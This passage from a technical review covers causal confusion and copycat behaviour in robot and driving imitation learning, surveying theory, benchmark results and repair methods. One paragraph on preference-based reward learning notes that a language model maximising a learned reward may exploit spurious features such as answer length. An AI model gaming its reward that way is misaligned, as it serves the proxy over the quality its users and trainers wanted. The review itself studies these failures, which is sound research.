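Scores have continued to improve. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.03% on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants for a model trained only on ordinary LIBERO, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, with 91.2% on reworded instructions. These models are clearly more robust than those of 2025. But LIBERO-Plus rewords instructions without changing the goal, so a model could score well while ignoring them. π0.5 came second to *ΔWAM*, 2.1 points behind, yet a version of π0.5 did the new task only 13.2% of the time in Fang and colleagues' test.

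General-purpose models may avoid much of the problem. Guo and colleagues picked three LIBERO-Plus tasks on which π0.5 did especially badly when the camera or the robot's starting pose changed. On one of them, putting a mug in a microwave, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.8% of the time. After they added a human operator's corrections to its prompt, it succeeded 99.6% of the time, with no further training. Moving the camera evidently doesn't hinder it much. It probably also helps that nobody had fine-tuned it on a few scenes with one task each. Guo and colleagues didn't change the instructions, though, so this doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would do a new task in a familiar scene.

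### Driving models that explain themselves

Some engineers hope that a driving model will rely less on spurious cues if it has to reason in words before it acts. Oh and Lee (2026) tested this in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, using five open models that take video and text. They trained two versions of each model on accident videos. Both versions described the scene and then chose to stop, slow down or keep going, but before choosing, one also had to write a counterfactual explanation of how the accident would not have happened without its cause.

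Oh and Lee then masked one thing at a time in the frames before the crash. If the explanations reflect the model's visual input, hiding the cause of the accident should change its decision more often than hiding something irrelevant. People who took the same test responded this way, but most of the models did not. Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 52.4% of cases when the cause was hidden, 54.6% when an irrelevant object was hidden and 51.9% when a patch of background was hidden. Without the explanations, all three figures were about 46%. Because hiding a patch of background changed about half of this model's decisions, they also seem rather unstable, which could obscure a weak response to the cause.

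The explanations changed how the models drove. In ordinary videos without accidents, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time with explanations and 25% without. Oh and Lee suspected that words about danger were triggering the caution, so they inserted text into the input. Text about hazards raised the rate from 69% to 72.25%, but neutral text raised it to 78.75%, so words about danger can't fully account for the caution.

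This caution can look like an improvement in an open-loop test. On recordings of ordinary driving, a model trained with counterfactual reasoning planned to move at least 0.3 metres sideways in 3.07% of cases, compared with 8.85% for a model trained without it. Because the driving is again mostly straight ahead, a model that rarely turns can have a low average error. Oh and Lee studied only open models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, and larger closed models may behave differently.

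### Rewards learned from preferences

A learned reward can depend on irrelevant features too. In preference-based reward learning, people compare pairs of recorded attempts at a task, and a program fits a reward r that explains their choices:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A second program then learns a policy to maximize this reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of what goes wrong, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward so they could check the results against it.

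| Simulated task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore depended on how far the spoon moved in that direction, when it should have depended on the spoon's distance from the mouth. The robot got more reward by moving the spoon past the patient's face and behind the head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast.

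In all three tasks, the bad policy earned more of the learned reward than the good policy, so poor optimisation doesn't explain these failures. As with a cloned driver, the learned rule worked on the recordings but failed in situations the new policy created. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles from the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed.

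Engineers may not know which inputs to remove. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) instead asks people to give a short reason with each preference, and it reports much less causal confusion than earlier methods. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) explains that language models have the same problem when they learn from human preferences. If people tended to prefer answers that happened to be longer, the learned reward may favour length itself, and a model that maximises it will write long answers regardless of their quality.

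## Deciding whether the fault is causal or a lack of coverage

An engineer whose clone follows the brake light could hide the light or record more driving in which the light and the pedestrian give conflicting cues. The choice depends on why the clone failed. De Haan and colleagues argue that it did not learn what causes the expert's action. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to poor coverage rather than to causes. In their view, the clone made a few errors that took it into situations the recording hardly covers, where it made more.

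### The argument from causes

Distribution shift changes how the expert's action correlates with spurious cues, but not how the action depends on its causes. De Haan and colleagues conclude that a policy must rely only on the causes to withstand every shift, and they prove a version of this. Suppose the observation consists of n variables, such as "pedestrian in view" and "light on". Each variable may or may not have an arrow to the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal diagrams. A learner that gets P(A | do(X)) right for every possible observation X must have the same diagram as the expert.

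If someone sets all the variables from outside, the past can no longer make any of them correlate with the action. The variables that still make a difference to the action are then exactly those with an arrow to it. The learner and the expert have the same action probabilities for every X, so the same variables make a difference to both. This proof assumes faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences except those the diagram implies. Here, that rules out arrows that never have any effect.

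The condition "every possible observation" is demanding because it includes scenes that no driver will ever see. A policy with the wrong diagram could still drive well if it would fail only in situations it never encounters.

The proof also doesn't provide a way to find the causes, and de Haan and colleagues couldn't find them statistically in MountainCar. In their diagram, a variable is a cause only if it still carries information about the action once the previous observation and action are known. They tested this with the previous action among the inputs. On their own, the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the previous action carried 0.654. Taking the preceding step into account reduced these figures to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so nothing looked like a cause. The physics is deterministic, so the preceding step already fixes the car's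 position and speed. Faithfulness fails in such recordings, although the proof needs it only after an intervention. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the learner has to intervene, by acting or by asking the expert.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a more general theorem. If an agent does nearly as well as possible after any of a very large set of changes to its environment, knowing what has changed but unable to retrain, it must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. The closer the agent comes to the best possible performance, the more accurate the model. "Learned" means that one could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, even if the agent doesn't store it explicitly. The theorem assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect its environment, which excludes driving, but Ceriscioli and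 Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend it to agents whose decisions do. The failures of cloned policies are consistent with the theorem, since an agent without a causal model must fail after some change, but they don't confirm it, because the theorem doesn't cover what a failing agent has learned. Passing a few tests with new camera angles also doesn't show that a robot has a causal model. Because the theorem holds however the agent was trained, it can't settle whether causal methods or broader data are the better way to make a policy robust.

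### The argument from coverage

Spencer and colleagues point out that the supposed confounder, the previous observation and action, is fully observed. They argue that the complete observation therefore predicts the action equally well whether it came about by itself or someone set it, so P(A | do(X)) = P(A | X). The two probabilities do differ for the light on its own, but a learner also sees the pedestrian. In the invented recording, pedestrian and light combine in four ways:

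| Pedestrian | Light | Frames | Frames with the driver braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| In view | On | 950 | 950 |
| In view | Off | 50 | 50 |
| Absent | On | 50 | 0 |
| Absent | Off | 8,950 | 0 |

In each row, the driver would do the same thing even if someone had staged the scene. A learner that estimated each row separately would find that the light makes no difference.

According to Spencer and colleagues, cloning will succeed given unlimited data, full support and a policy class (the set of rules the network can represent) that includes the expert's rule. Full support means every situation occurs in the record at least occasionally. If the light went out as soon as the driver released the pedal, the third row would be empty, and more hours of the same driving would never fill it. The clone might do anything when a passenger taps the brake on an empty road.

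The two arguments are compatible. Under Spencer and colleagues' conditions, a clone gets P(A | do(X)) right for every X, and de Haan and colleagues prove that such a clone has learned the right diagram. The two groups disagree about records that fall short of these conditions, as real ones do. Spencer and colleagues think that a clone with too little data or too limited a network must make some errors, and that these are concentrated in a few situations. The light-following rule, for example, makes all its errors in the two middle rows of the table.

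To support this, Spencer and colleagues trained clones on 25 expert runs per task, with and without the previous action as an input. These are average rewards for four of the tasks:

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone with the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

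In MountainCar, adding the previous action to the policy's input did no harm, unlike in de Haan and colleagues' test. Spencer and colleagues attribute this difference to stronger optimisation and different networks. Rewards did drop in Walker2d and Ant, but they varied a lot between runs. The comparison doesn't include Hopper or the Atari games, where de Haan and colleagues also saw the problem. The Walker2d and Ant robots observe everything they need at each step, whereas Wen and colleagues' copycat policies had to use past observations.

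### How small errors add up

Suppose a clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the expert's situations, and the task lasts T steps. In the worst case, one mistake takes the clone into unfamiliar situations, where it gets every later step wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with probability ε at each, and can lead to up to T mistakes in total. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T × ε × T = T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) compares this with a clone whose error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself. That rate already includes the effects of earlier mistakes, so the expected number is only Tε.

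With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, T²ε is 100 and Tε is 1. A bound of 100 mistakes in 100 steps is no guarantee, though the real number is usually lower. Ross and colleagues cite an example that resembles a copycat, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. It is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, but in use it is given its own previous prediction. If the items are zeros and ones, one error can make all the following predictions wrong until another error cancels it, and the expected number of mistakes in 100 steps is about 29.

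Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. They define C as the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the clone visits a situation to how often the expert does.

| Regime | Policy class includes the expert's rule | Expert visits every situation the clone will meet | Worst case for cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Near 0 mistakes with enough data |
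| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | TCε or T²ε, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | No | T²ε |

In the braking example, a pedestrian is in view with the light off in 0.5% of the recorded frames. If the clone spends 10% of its time in that situation, C is 10/0.5 = 20, provided no other situation has a larger ratio. The bound TCε is then 100 × 20 × 0.01 = 20 mistakes. If some mistakes do more harm than others, TCε also has to be multiplied by the most harm that one wrong action can do when the expert takes over afterwards. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems are in the Goldilocks regime, where their method, ALICE, can reach Tε with a simulator and no further help from the expert. In the hard regime, reaching Tε requires repeated access to the expert.

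*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the loss in reward can grow in proportion to T instead of T². This requires a deterministic expert that applies one rule throughout, a policy class that includes that rule, and training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. The result makes the easy regime look even easier, but the paper largely leaves aside policy classes that don't include the expert's rule.

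Errors can be much worse when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that seem harmless. An error that grows by 10% per step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Plain cloning avoids this growth if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out, which supports the argument from coverage. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording can spread the data enough.

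### Robots that have to remember

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of coverage, using tasks that a robot can't do without history. In one simulated task, a robot types the password 1112134 on nine buttons that change places in every trial. After a 1, the next digit may be 1, 2 or 3, so the robot has to know how many buttons it has pressed. One policy received a window of past frames, and an "oracle" policy received the true number of presses. The oracle scored much higher, but the policy with past frames did better than earlier work had suggested.

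Part of the reason was action chunking, in which a policy predicts a series of future actions at once. Sobol Mark and colleagues compared chunks of 10 and 50 actions, and trained a classifier to recover the number of pressed buttons from each policy's internal features. The classifier did well on expert recordings with both policies, but on the policies' own attempts it did 7.2 times worse with short chunks and 2.9 times worse with long ones. Short chunks also lowered the history policy's score considerably but hardly affected the oracle. Sobol Mark and colleagues infer that predicting further ahead makes a policy learn features that work better outside the recordings.

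Zhang and colleagues have a different explanation for why chunks help. A robot carries out most of a chunk without a new observation, so its errors have fewer chances to affect its next decision. They prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially in systems that settle down by themselves after a disturbance, and they find that it helps even when a policy observes the full state and needs no history. Both explanations may be right, but stability alone doesn't explain why, in the password task, a policy trained to predict 50 actions but carrying out only 10 at a time did significantly better than a policy trained to predict 10.

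Sobol Mark and colleagues then tried to teach the policy the right feature directly. While the policy learned to imitate, its image encoder (the part that turns pictures into features) also had to predict the true number of buttons pressed. This made the encoder more accurate on new expert recordings, but on the policy's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%. Guessing among the seven possible numbers would give about 14%. The share of digits typed correctly fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

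They conclude that the bottleneck is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled demonstrators seldom make mistakes and correct them. De Haan and colleagues could reply that the encoder had learned a spurious cue for the number, perhaps something about the demonstrators' timing, and that the oracle did well because it received the true cause. This is only one task, but it shows that labelling the right cause in the training data is not enough if the policy has to infer that cause in situations the data don't cover.

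Their own remedy, Big Picture Policies (BPP), changes the policy's input. Someone first decides which events matter in a task, such as a spoonful of sugar dropping into the coffee. A vision-language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then checks the robot's camera images once a second to detect whether each event has happened. The policy receives the current frame and one key frame for each event. A robot that misses the sugar three times has a history unlike any demonstration, but its key frames are the same as the expert's. The vision-language model takes 3 to 5 seconds to respond, so during training the policy doesn't get key frames from the last 3 seconds.

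In simulation, BPP did better than every method except the oracle, and in one task it beat the oracle too. Sobol Mark and colleagues also tested it on a real two-armed robot, alongside the past-token prediction of Torne and colleagues:

| Task | Current frame only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in six drawers | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
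| Swap two mugs | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Unstack and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

The puzzle figures are the average share of the task completed, and BPP finished the whole puzzle in only 2 of 18 trials. With plain history, the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows when its gripper was empty. Past-token prediction helped where past actions show how much of the task is done. It didn't help with the drawers, because the arm pulls away the same way whether it found no key or failed to grasp one.

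The policies in the table learned the mug task from 200 demonstrations. When Sobol Mark and colleagues added more, from a pool of 900, the plain-history policy at first did worse but eventually caught up with BPP, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. BPP fits both the causal and the coverage accounts. It improves coverage by removing irrelevant differences between histories, but only because a person who understands the task has chosen what is relevant.

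### Telling the two apart in practice

Both sides agree that a clone can fail when a cause is missing from the recorded data. The important question is then whether the clone can still match the expert's reward.

If the cause is in the record, the engineer can count how often it disagrees with the suspected cue. The braking recording has 100 such frames, which is enough in principle to learn the right rule, so a better network or more weight on those frames may fix the fault. If the two never disagree, more recordings of the same kind won't help, and the engineer has to remove the cue or collect data in which it is no longer correlated with the cause.

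One can also give the policy the true value of the cause as an extra input, as Sobol Mark and colleagues did with their oracle. If the policy then performs well, it can act on the cause but has trouble inferring it from its observations.

Training on more data is a less reliable check, because a clone that doesn't improve may still lack coverage. The mug-swapping robot got worse before it got better, and extra recordings may contain little new, as with Codevilla and colleagues' cars.

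## Repairing a policy with the demonstrations alone

An engineer who has found a spurious cue may be unable to record more demonstrations and unwilling to test a faulty policy in a real car. The remaining option is to train differently on the existing recordings. The choice of method depends mostly on how much the engineer already knows about the cue.

### Hiding a known cue

The obvious repair is to hide the cue, as model B's mask hid the dashboard. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) tried this with the Atari game Pong in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. An ordinary clone relied on the score display and played poorly whether or not the display was visible. A clone trained with the score masked could also play with the score showing. The right move in Pong doesn't depend on the score, so the mask hid nothing the clone needed.

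To hide the previous action, one can give the policy a single camera frame, but this also hides how fast everything is moving. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, measured the cost in the NoCrash benchmark's dense traffic. They trained clones with and without a speedometer reading and counted successful runs:

| Clone's camera input | With speedometer | Without speedometer |
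|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Several past frames as well | 33.0% | 25.7% |

Most of the training data comes from light traffic, where the car's own speed may be the main information missing from a single image. The single-frame clone therefore loses little and avoids the copycat problem when it has a speedometer, but it rarely reaches its destination without one. Dropping the history is a good repair only if another input supplies the information the policy needed from it.

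History dropout is a compromise that randomly blanks out past frames during training. In the same test, it succeeded in 34.0% of runs with a speedometer and 25.3% without one, about the same as keeping the whole history.

### Removing only part of the previous action

Wen and colleagues introduced a more selective method, the target-conditioned adversary, in 2020 alongside their tests with the action predictability ratio. The policy still receives the history, but training removes some information about the previous action from the policy's internal features.

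Three networks train together. An encoder E turns the history into features e, and a decoder F uses them to predict the expert's current action aₜ. The adversary D predicts the previous action aₜ₋₁ from the features and the current action. The objective is:

min over E and F, max over D: L(F(e), aₜ) + λ · KL(p(e) ‖ N(0, I)) − α · L(D(μ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

L is the prediction error, so the first term is ordinary cloning. The middle term is an information bottleneck. The encoder E adds random noise to its features (μ is their average before the noise), and the penalty grows with the amount of information that gets through. In the last term, D reduces its error while E increases it, which pushes E to discard whatever D could use. λ and α set the strength of the two penalties.

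It matters that D also receives the current action. In the traffic-light recording, the brake is on for 60 steps and the throttle for 40, so the previous action has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The current action already accounts for 0.90 of them. If D didn't receive it, D could use the colour of the light, because a green light nearly always means that the previous action was throttle. The encoder would then have to discard the colour, which is what the driver was responding to. When D has the current action, it gains nothing from the colour. Only information about the remaining 0.07 bits, which concern whether the driver has just moved off, can help D predict the previous action. The encoder can therefore keep everything that the two actions share.

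Wen and colleagues tested this on their six simulated robots. These are the average rewards:

| Task | One frame | Two frames | Adversary without the current action | Full method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 1,629 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 795 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,310 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 322 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
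| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 607 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −55 | −54 | −10 |

Giving the adversary the current action made a large difference in Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and almost none in Walker2d and Reacher. In five of the six tasks, history dropout did worse than plain cloning with two frames. The bottleneck also accounts for some of the improvement. In HalfCheetah, it scored 1,260 without an adversary, so the adversary added nothing there.

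Wen and colleagues also repeated their test for leftover information in Hopper, using a version of their method without the bottleneck. The error in recovering the previous action with the features was now 0.0060, no better than the 0.0050 from the current action alone, so the method had removed nearly all the excess information.

But in several of these tasks the robot has at most a few dozen inputs, whereas a camera image has many thousands. The 2020 paper acknowledges that the improvement on images was not yet significant. When Wen and colleagues retested the adversary on images a year later, with larger networks and new settings, it earned a reward of 270 on HalfCheetah, compared with 615 for plain cloning. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, found that the adversary did worse than plain cloning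 with history in five of six NoCrash conditions. They attribute this to the difficulty of adversarial training with large inputs.

### Giving more weight to the moments of change

The keyframe paper takes a simpler approach, giving some frames more weight in training. Suppose that, in the 100-step traffic-light recording, the best driving policy a network can realistically learn gets three ordinary frames wrong. A copycat gets only one frame wrong, the one where the light turns green, so ordinary training selects the copycat. If that frame counts five times, the copycat has five errors to the better policy's three, and training selects the better policy.

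More generally, a copycat fits the demonstrations better than the best policy when the share of frames where the action changes is smaller than the best policy's error rate. Wen and colleagues concede that this argument isn't fully rigorous, since some third policy might both drive well and fit the data better than the copycat. But the argument does explain why the problem is worse with camera images, which make a good policy harder to learn.

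To find the important frames, the method trains a small network to predict each action from the earlier ones, without any images. Frames where this network makes large errors get more weight when the policy trains. One version gives the same extra weight to every frame whose error is above a cut-off, and another increases the weight smoothly with the error. The calculation takes less than 15 minutes even for 100 hours of driving, and the finished policy runs exactly like one trained by ordinary behavioral cloning.

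In dense NoCrash traffic, reweighting raised the success rate from 33.0% to 43.4% with a speedometer and from 25.7% to 36.8% without one. With the speedometer, the reweighted policy only matched the single-frame clone's success rate, but it had fewer collisions. Reweighting also raised the rewards of three simulated robots that learned from images, from 740 to 951 in Hopper, from 615 to 819 in HalfCheetah and from 614 to 769 in Walker2d.

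Success depends heavily on which frames get more weight. Giving more weight to rare kinds of action reduced the success rate with a speedometer to 20.3%. Boosting, which repeatedly adds weight wherever the clone itself makes errors, reduced it to 3.0%.

Another result supports Spencer and colleagues' view that some of these failures come from weak optimisation. In the setting without a speedometer, the reweighted policy had a lower unweighted error than the plain clone, even on the training data. Plain training minimises that error, so it must have settled on the copycat rule even though a better fit was available.

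If the moments of change get too much weight, the policy learns too little from everything else, and some of the test cars then failed to stay in their lane. The method could also give extra weight to a demonstrator's mistakes. If a demonstrator twitches the wheel for no reason, the small network will predict the twitch badly, and the twitch will count for more in training. Wen and colleagues didn't see this in their experiments, but their experts were programs, and human demonstrators are probably less consistent.

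### Predicting the change in the action

Chuang and colleagues process the past frames and the current image in separate networks. A memory network takes the past frames and learns to predict the residual, rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁, which is the change in the expert's action since the previous step. A second network takes the current image and the memory network's features, m, and predicts the action itself. A stop-gradient between them prevents the second network's training from changing the memory network.

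The aim is for m to contain as much information as possible about the current action beyond what the previous action already provides. This is the conditional mutual information I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁). Once the previous action is known, predicting the current action is the same as predicting the residual, so:

I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) = H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | m, aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | m)

The inequality holds because extra information can only reduce entropy on average. H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) depends only on the expert, so the memory network can raise the lower bound by making the residual easier to predict from m. During a long wait at a red light, for example, the residual is zero, and a memory of having braked helps very little in predicting it. The paper acknowledges the objective doesn't guarantee that m contains nothing about the previous action.

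Chuang and colleagues compared the methods on NoCrash in the training town, without a speedometer. These are the average numbers of successful runs out of 100:

| Method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| Plain history | 67.1 | 34.1 |
| Target-conditioned adversary | 58.0 | 31.2 |
| Keyframe reweighting | 74.4 | 41.9 |
| Residual prediction | 78.1 | 52.0 |

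Residual prediction also came first in new weather and in a new town. A further test replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one, so that the car seemed to be standing still, at moments when it was moving and the policy would otherwise have kept driving. The plain clone chose to stop in 40.9% of cases, the reweighted one in 23.0% and the one with residual prediction in 16.2%. Some of these stops may have been sensible, because a moving car ahead would also appear to be standing still, but that applies to all three policies.

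It is less clear that predicting the residual causes the improvement. When the memory network instead learned to predict the previous action, the spurious cue itself, the policy still completed 47.0 runs in dense traffic, compared with 34.1 for the plain clone. Much of the improvement may therefore come from keeping the history in a separate network. A car that drove with the memory network but no current image failed every run, so the residual features are also not enough on their own.

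These results, from 2021 and 2022, are for a simple driving model. Other systems scored higher on CARLA at the time, but Chuang and colleagues kept the simple model to study copycat behaviour in isolation.

### Masking objects and following the expert's gaze

Sometimes the engineer suspects that the cue is a visible object but doesn't know which one. Park and colleagues' method, OREO, hides objects at random. It first trains an image-compression network that describes each patch of a picture with one of 512 codes. Patches that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. For each training image, OREO then drops each code with probability one half, which removes every patch with that code from the policy's features. In the dashboard example, this would hide the light about half the time, and the policy would have to learn to look for the pedestrian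 too.

Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done. They scaled the scores so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Plain cloning averaged 73.2% and OREO 105.6%. DropBlock, which hides random blocks of the policy's features without regard to objects, averaged 91.7%. Dropout, which hides single features, averaged 79.0%, and Cutout, which hides a square patch of the image, averaged 69.5%, less than plain cloning. The medians were closer, at 44.1% for plain cloning, 49.8% for DropBlock and 51.2% for OREO, which suggests that a few games account for much of OREO's lead over DropBlock. In the CARLA simulator, a clone trained on 150 demonstrations completed 70% of one-turn routes with OREO and 43% without it.

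OREO works only with images, and it doesn't identify which objects are causes, so it hides the pedestrian as often as the light. It also doesn't determine what the policy should do when both are visible and give conflicting cues, which is the case that matters in driving.

The expert's eyes may indicate which objects are relevant. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They turned the gaze points into a mask for each frame, including points from shortly before and after, since people remember what they have just looked at and often look ahead to what will matter next. The training loss is:

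total loss = cloning loss + λ × squared difference between the policy's activation map and the gaze mask

The activation map shows which parts of the image produce the strongest responses in the network's last image-processing layer. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy would ignore spurious cues if the expert's gaze also ignored them and one could reconstruct all the policy's features from the gaze. They acknowledge that neither condition really holds. People glance at distractions, and gaze doesn't provide all the information a policy needs.

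They also retested OREO, this time on 15 games with human demonstrations. The figures are average improvements over plain cloning:

| Method | Ordinary games | Previous action on screen |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Gaze | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Gaze and OREO | 21.9% | 29.3% |

The abstract's much larger figure, 179%, compares the gain from gaze with the gains of other methods. OREO still helped on average, but less reliably than its original results suggest. In Seaquest with the previous action on the screen, OREO raised the score from 454 to 753 in 2021 but lowered it from 406 to 389 in the retest. The retest used different demonstrations and settings, so it isn't an exact replication.

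In driving, using gaze improved the score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. Recording gaze for every demonstration may not be necessary, because the method still worked reasonably well in two games with only 20% of the gaze data. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues didn't design the method to address copycat behaviour over time. Even when a driver is rightly watching the road ahead, a policy can still infer the previous action from how that stretch of road has moved between frames.

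### When nobody knows the cue

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Causal-ACT, an extension of the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT) policy that tries to learn which inputs matter. During training, a random mask switches each image feature on or off. The policy also receives the mask, so it learns to act with many subsets of features. The next step is to find the best subset.

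With n features there are 2ⁿ possible masks. Here n is 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600, so Chen and colleagues can't try them all. Instead, they run the policy with a sample of masks, record the rewards and fit a linear model that estimates how much each feature adds to the reward. A linear model can't represent features that are useful only in combination. Causal-ACT also needs more than demonstrations, because its search requires trial runs with a known reward.

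They tested Causal-ACT with a simulated two-armed robot that picks up a red cube and passes it from one hand to the other. Six irrelevant cubes lay on the table in every demonstration. When they removed these cubes, ACT's success rate fell from 89% to 23%, while Causal-ACT's fell only from 96% to 82%. (The paper's text gives 88% for the last figure, but its table gives 82%.) With a mask chosen at random, the success rate was 48%, so some of the improvement seems to come from training with random masks, much as in OREO. With all features switched on, it was 2%, probably because the policy had almost never trained that way.

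Collecting more varied demonstrations worked at least as well as Causal-ACT. When the number of irrelevant cubes in the demonstrations varied evenly from one to six, plain ACT succeeded 91% of the time in tests with none on the table. It succeeded only 34% of the time when the demonstrations always had six and varied only their colours and positions. Causal-ACT is therefore most useful when people can run the robot but can't collect varied demonstrations.

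Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, apply causal theory to the driving system VAD without any trial runs. They worry about contexts that influence several parts of the system at once. If other cars brake mostly at junctions, for example, the planner may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one. The textbook remedy is backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) P(z)

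Y is the plan, S is the scene and z is the context. The method estimates how the plan depends on the scene within each context, then averages these estimates, weighting each context by how common it is overall.

The formula requires a record of the context, which driving data lacks. Tang and colleagues therefore run a trained VAD over the data and group its features into clusters, which stand in for typical contexts. They then train a new network that estimates how much of each feature these clusters predict and subtracts some of it. In their supplement, they describe this as an approximation to backdoor adjustment but do not prove that it recovers the causal effect. The method assumes that the spurious part of a feature is added to the useful part. The clusters also come from a model that may itself be confused, so they may not match the real confounders.

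The starting model was VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD. On nuScenes recordings, its average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.74 metres to 0.54 metres, and its collision rate fell from 0.44% to 0.11%. These are open-loop results. The gain was smaller in closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, where the success rate rose from 14.18% to 19.42%. DriveMoE, another system in the same comparison, reached 48.64%.

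Tang and colleagues also report that CausalVAD relies less on the speed reading than VAD-tiny does. When they halved the reading, CausalVAD's error was 2.84 metres and VAD-tiny's was 3.80. CausalVAD also had the lower error with the correct speed, and halving the reading increased both errors about fivefold. The test therefore gives little reason to think that CausalVAD has stopped using speed as a shortcut.

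### When the policy uses too little of its past

The repairs for copycat behaviour all reduce the influence of past actions. Torne and colleagues do the opposite for diffusion policies, which make too little use of their history. Their method, past-token prediction, trains a policy to reconstruct its past actions, which it can do only if it keeps information about them.

Training on long histories of images takes a lot of memory, so they divide it into three stages:

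1. Train the image encoder on only a few frames, with a long series of future actions to predict.
2. Freeze the encoder, compute the features of every training image once and store them.
3. Train the policy head, the part that produces actions, on long histories of stored features, with both past and future actions to predict.

This division works because the benefit of past-token prediction comes from training the policy head. On one simulated task, applying it to the head alone did as well as applying it to the whole network, while applying it to the encoder alone did much worse. Storing the features also let the policies match the performance of ordinary training in 20% of the time.

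Past-token prediction can also help choose actions while the robot is working. The policy generates several candidate action sequences, each of which includes a reconstruction of the robot's past actions. The robot then carries out the candidate whose reconstruction most closely matches what it actually did. On three difficult simulated tasks, choosing among five candidates instead of accepting the first raised the success rate by about 5%.

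On four real-world tasks that require memory, policies trained with past-token prediction succeeded 70% of the time on average. Policies without history averaged 15%, and policies with history but no past-token prediction almost never succeeded in three of the four tasks. In one task, the robot had to replace a roll of tape and remember which roll was the old one. It succeeded 80% of the time with past-token prediction and never without it.

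Keeping past actions helps in some tasks, even though removing them helped before. In the traffic-light example, the previous action is only a substitute for the light, which the camera can see. When a robot has to deliver two scoops, the right action depends on what it has already done, which the current image may not show. Past actions can also reveal a demonstrator's strategy. If some people go around an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a robot that has started left should continue left. An adversary that removed this information would remove part of the reason for the expert's next action.

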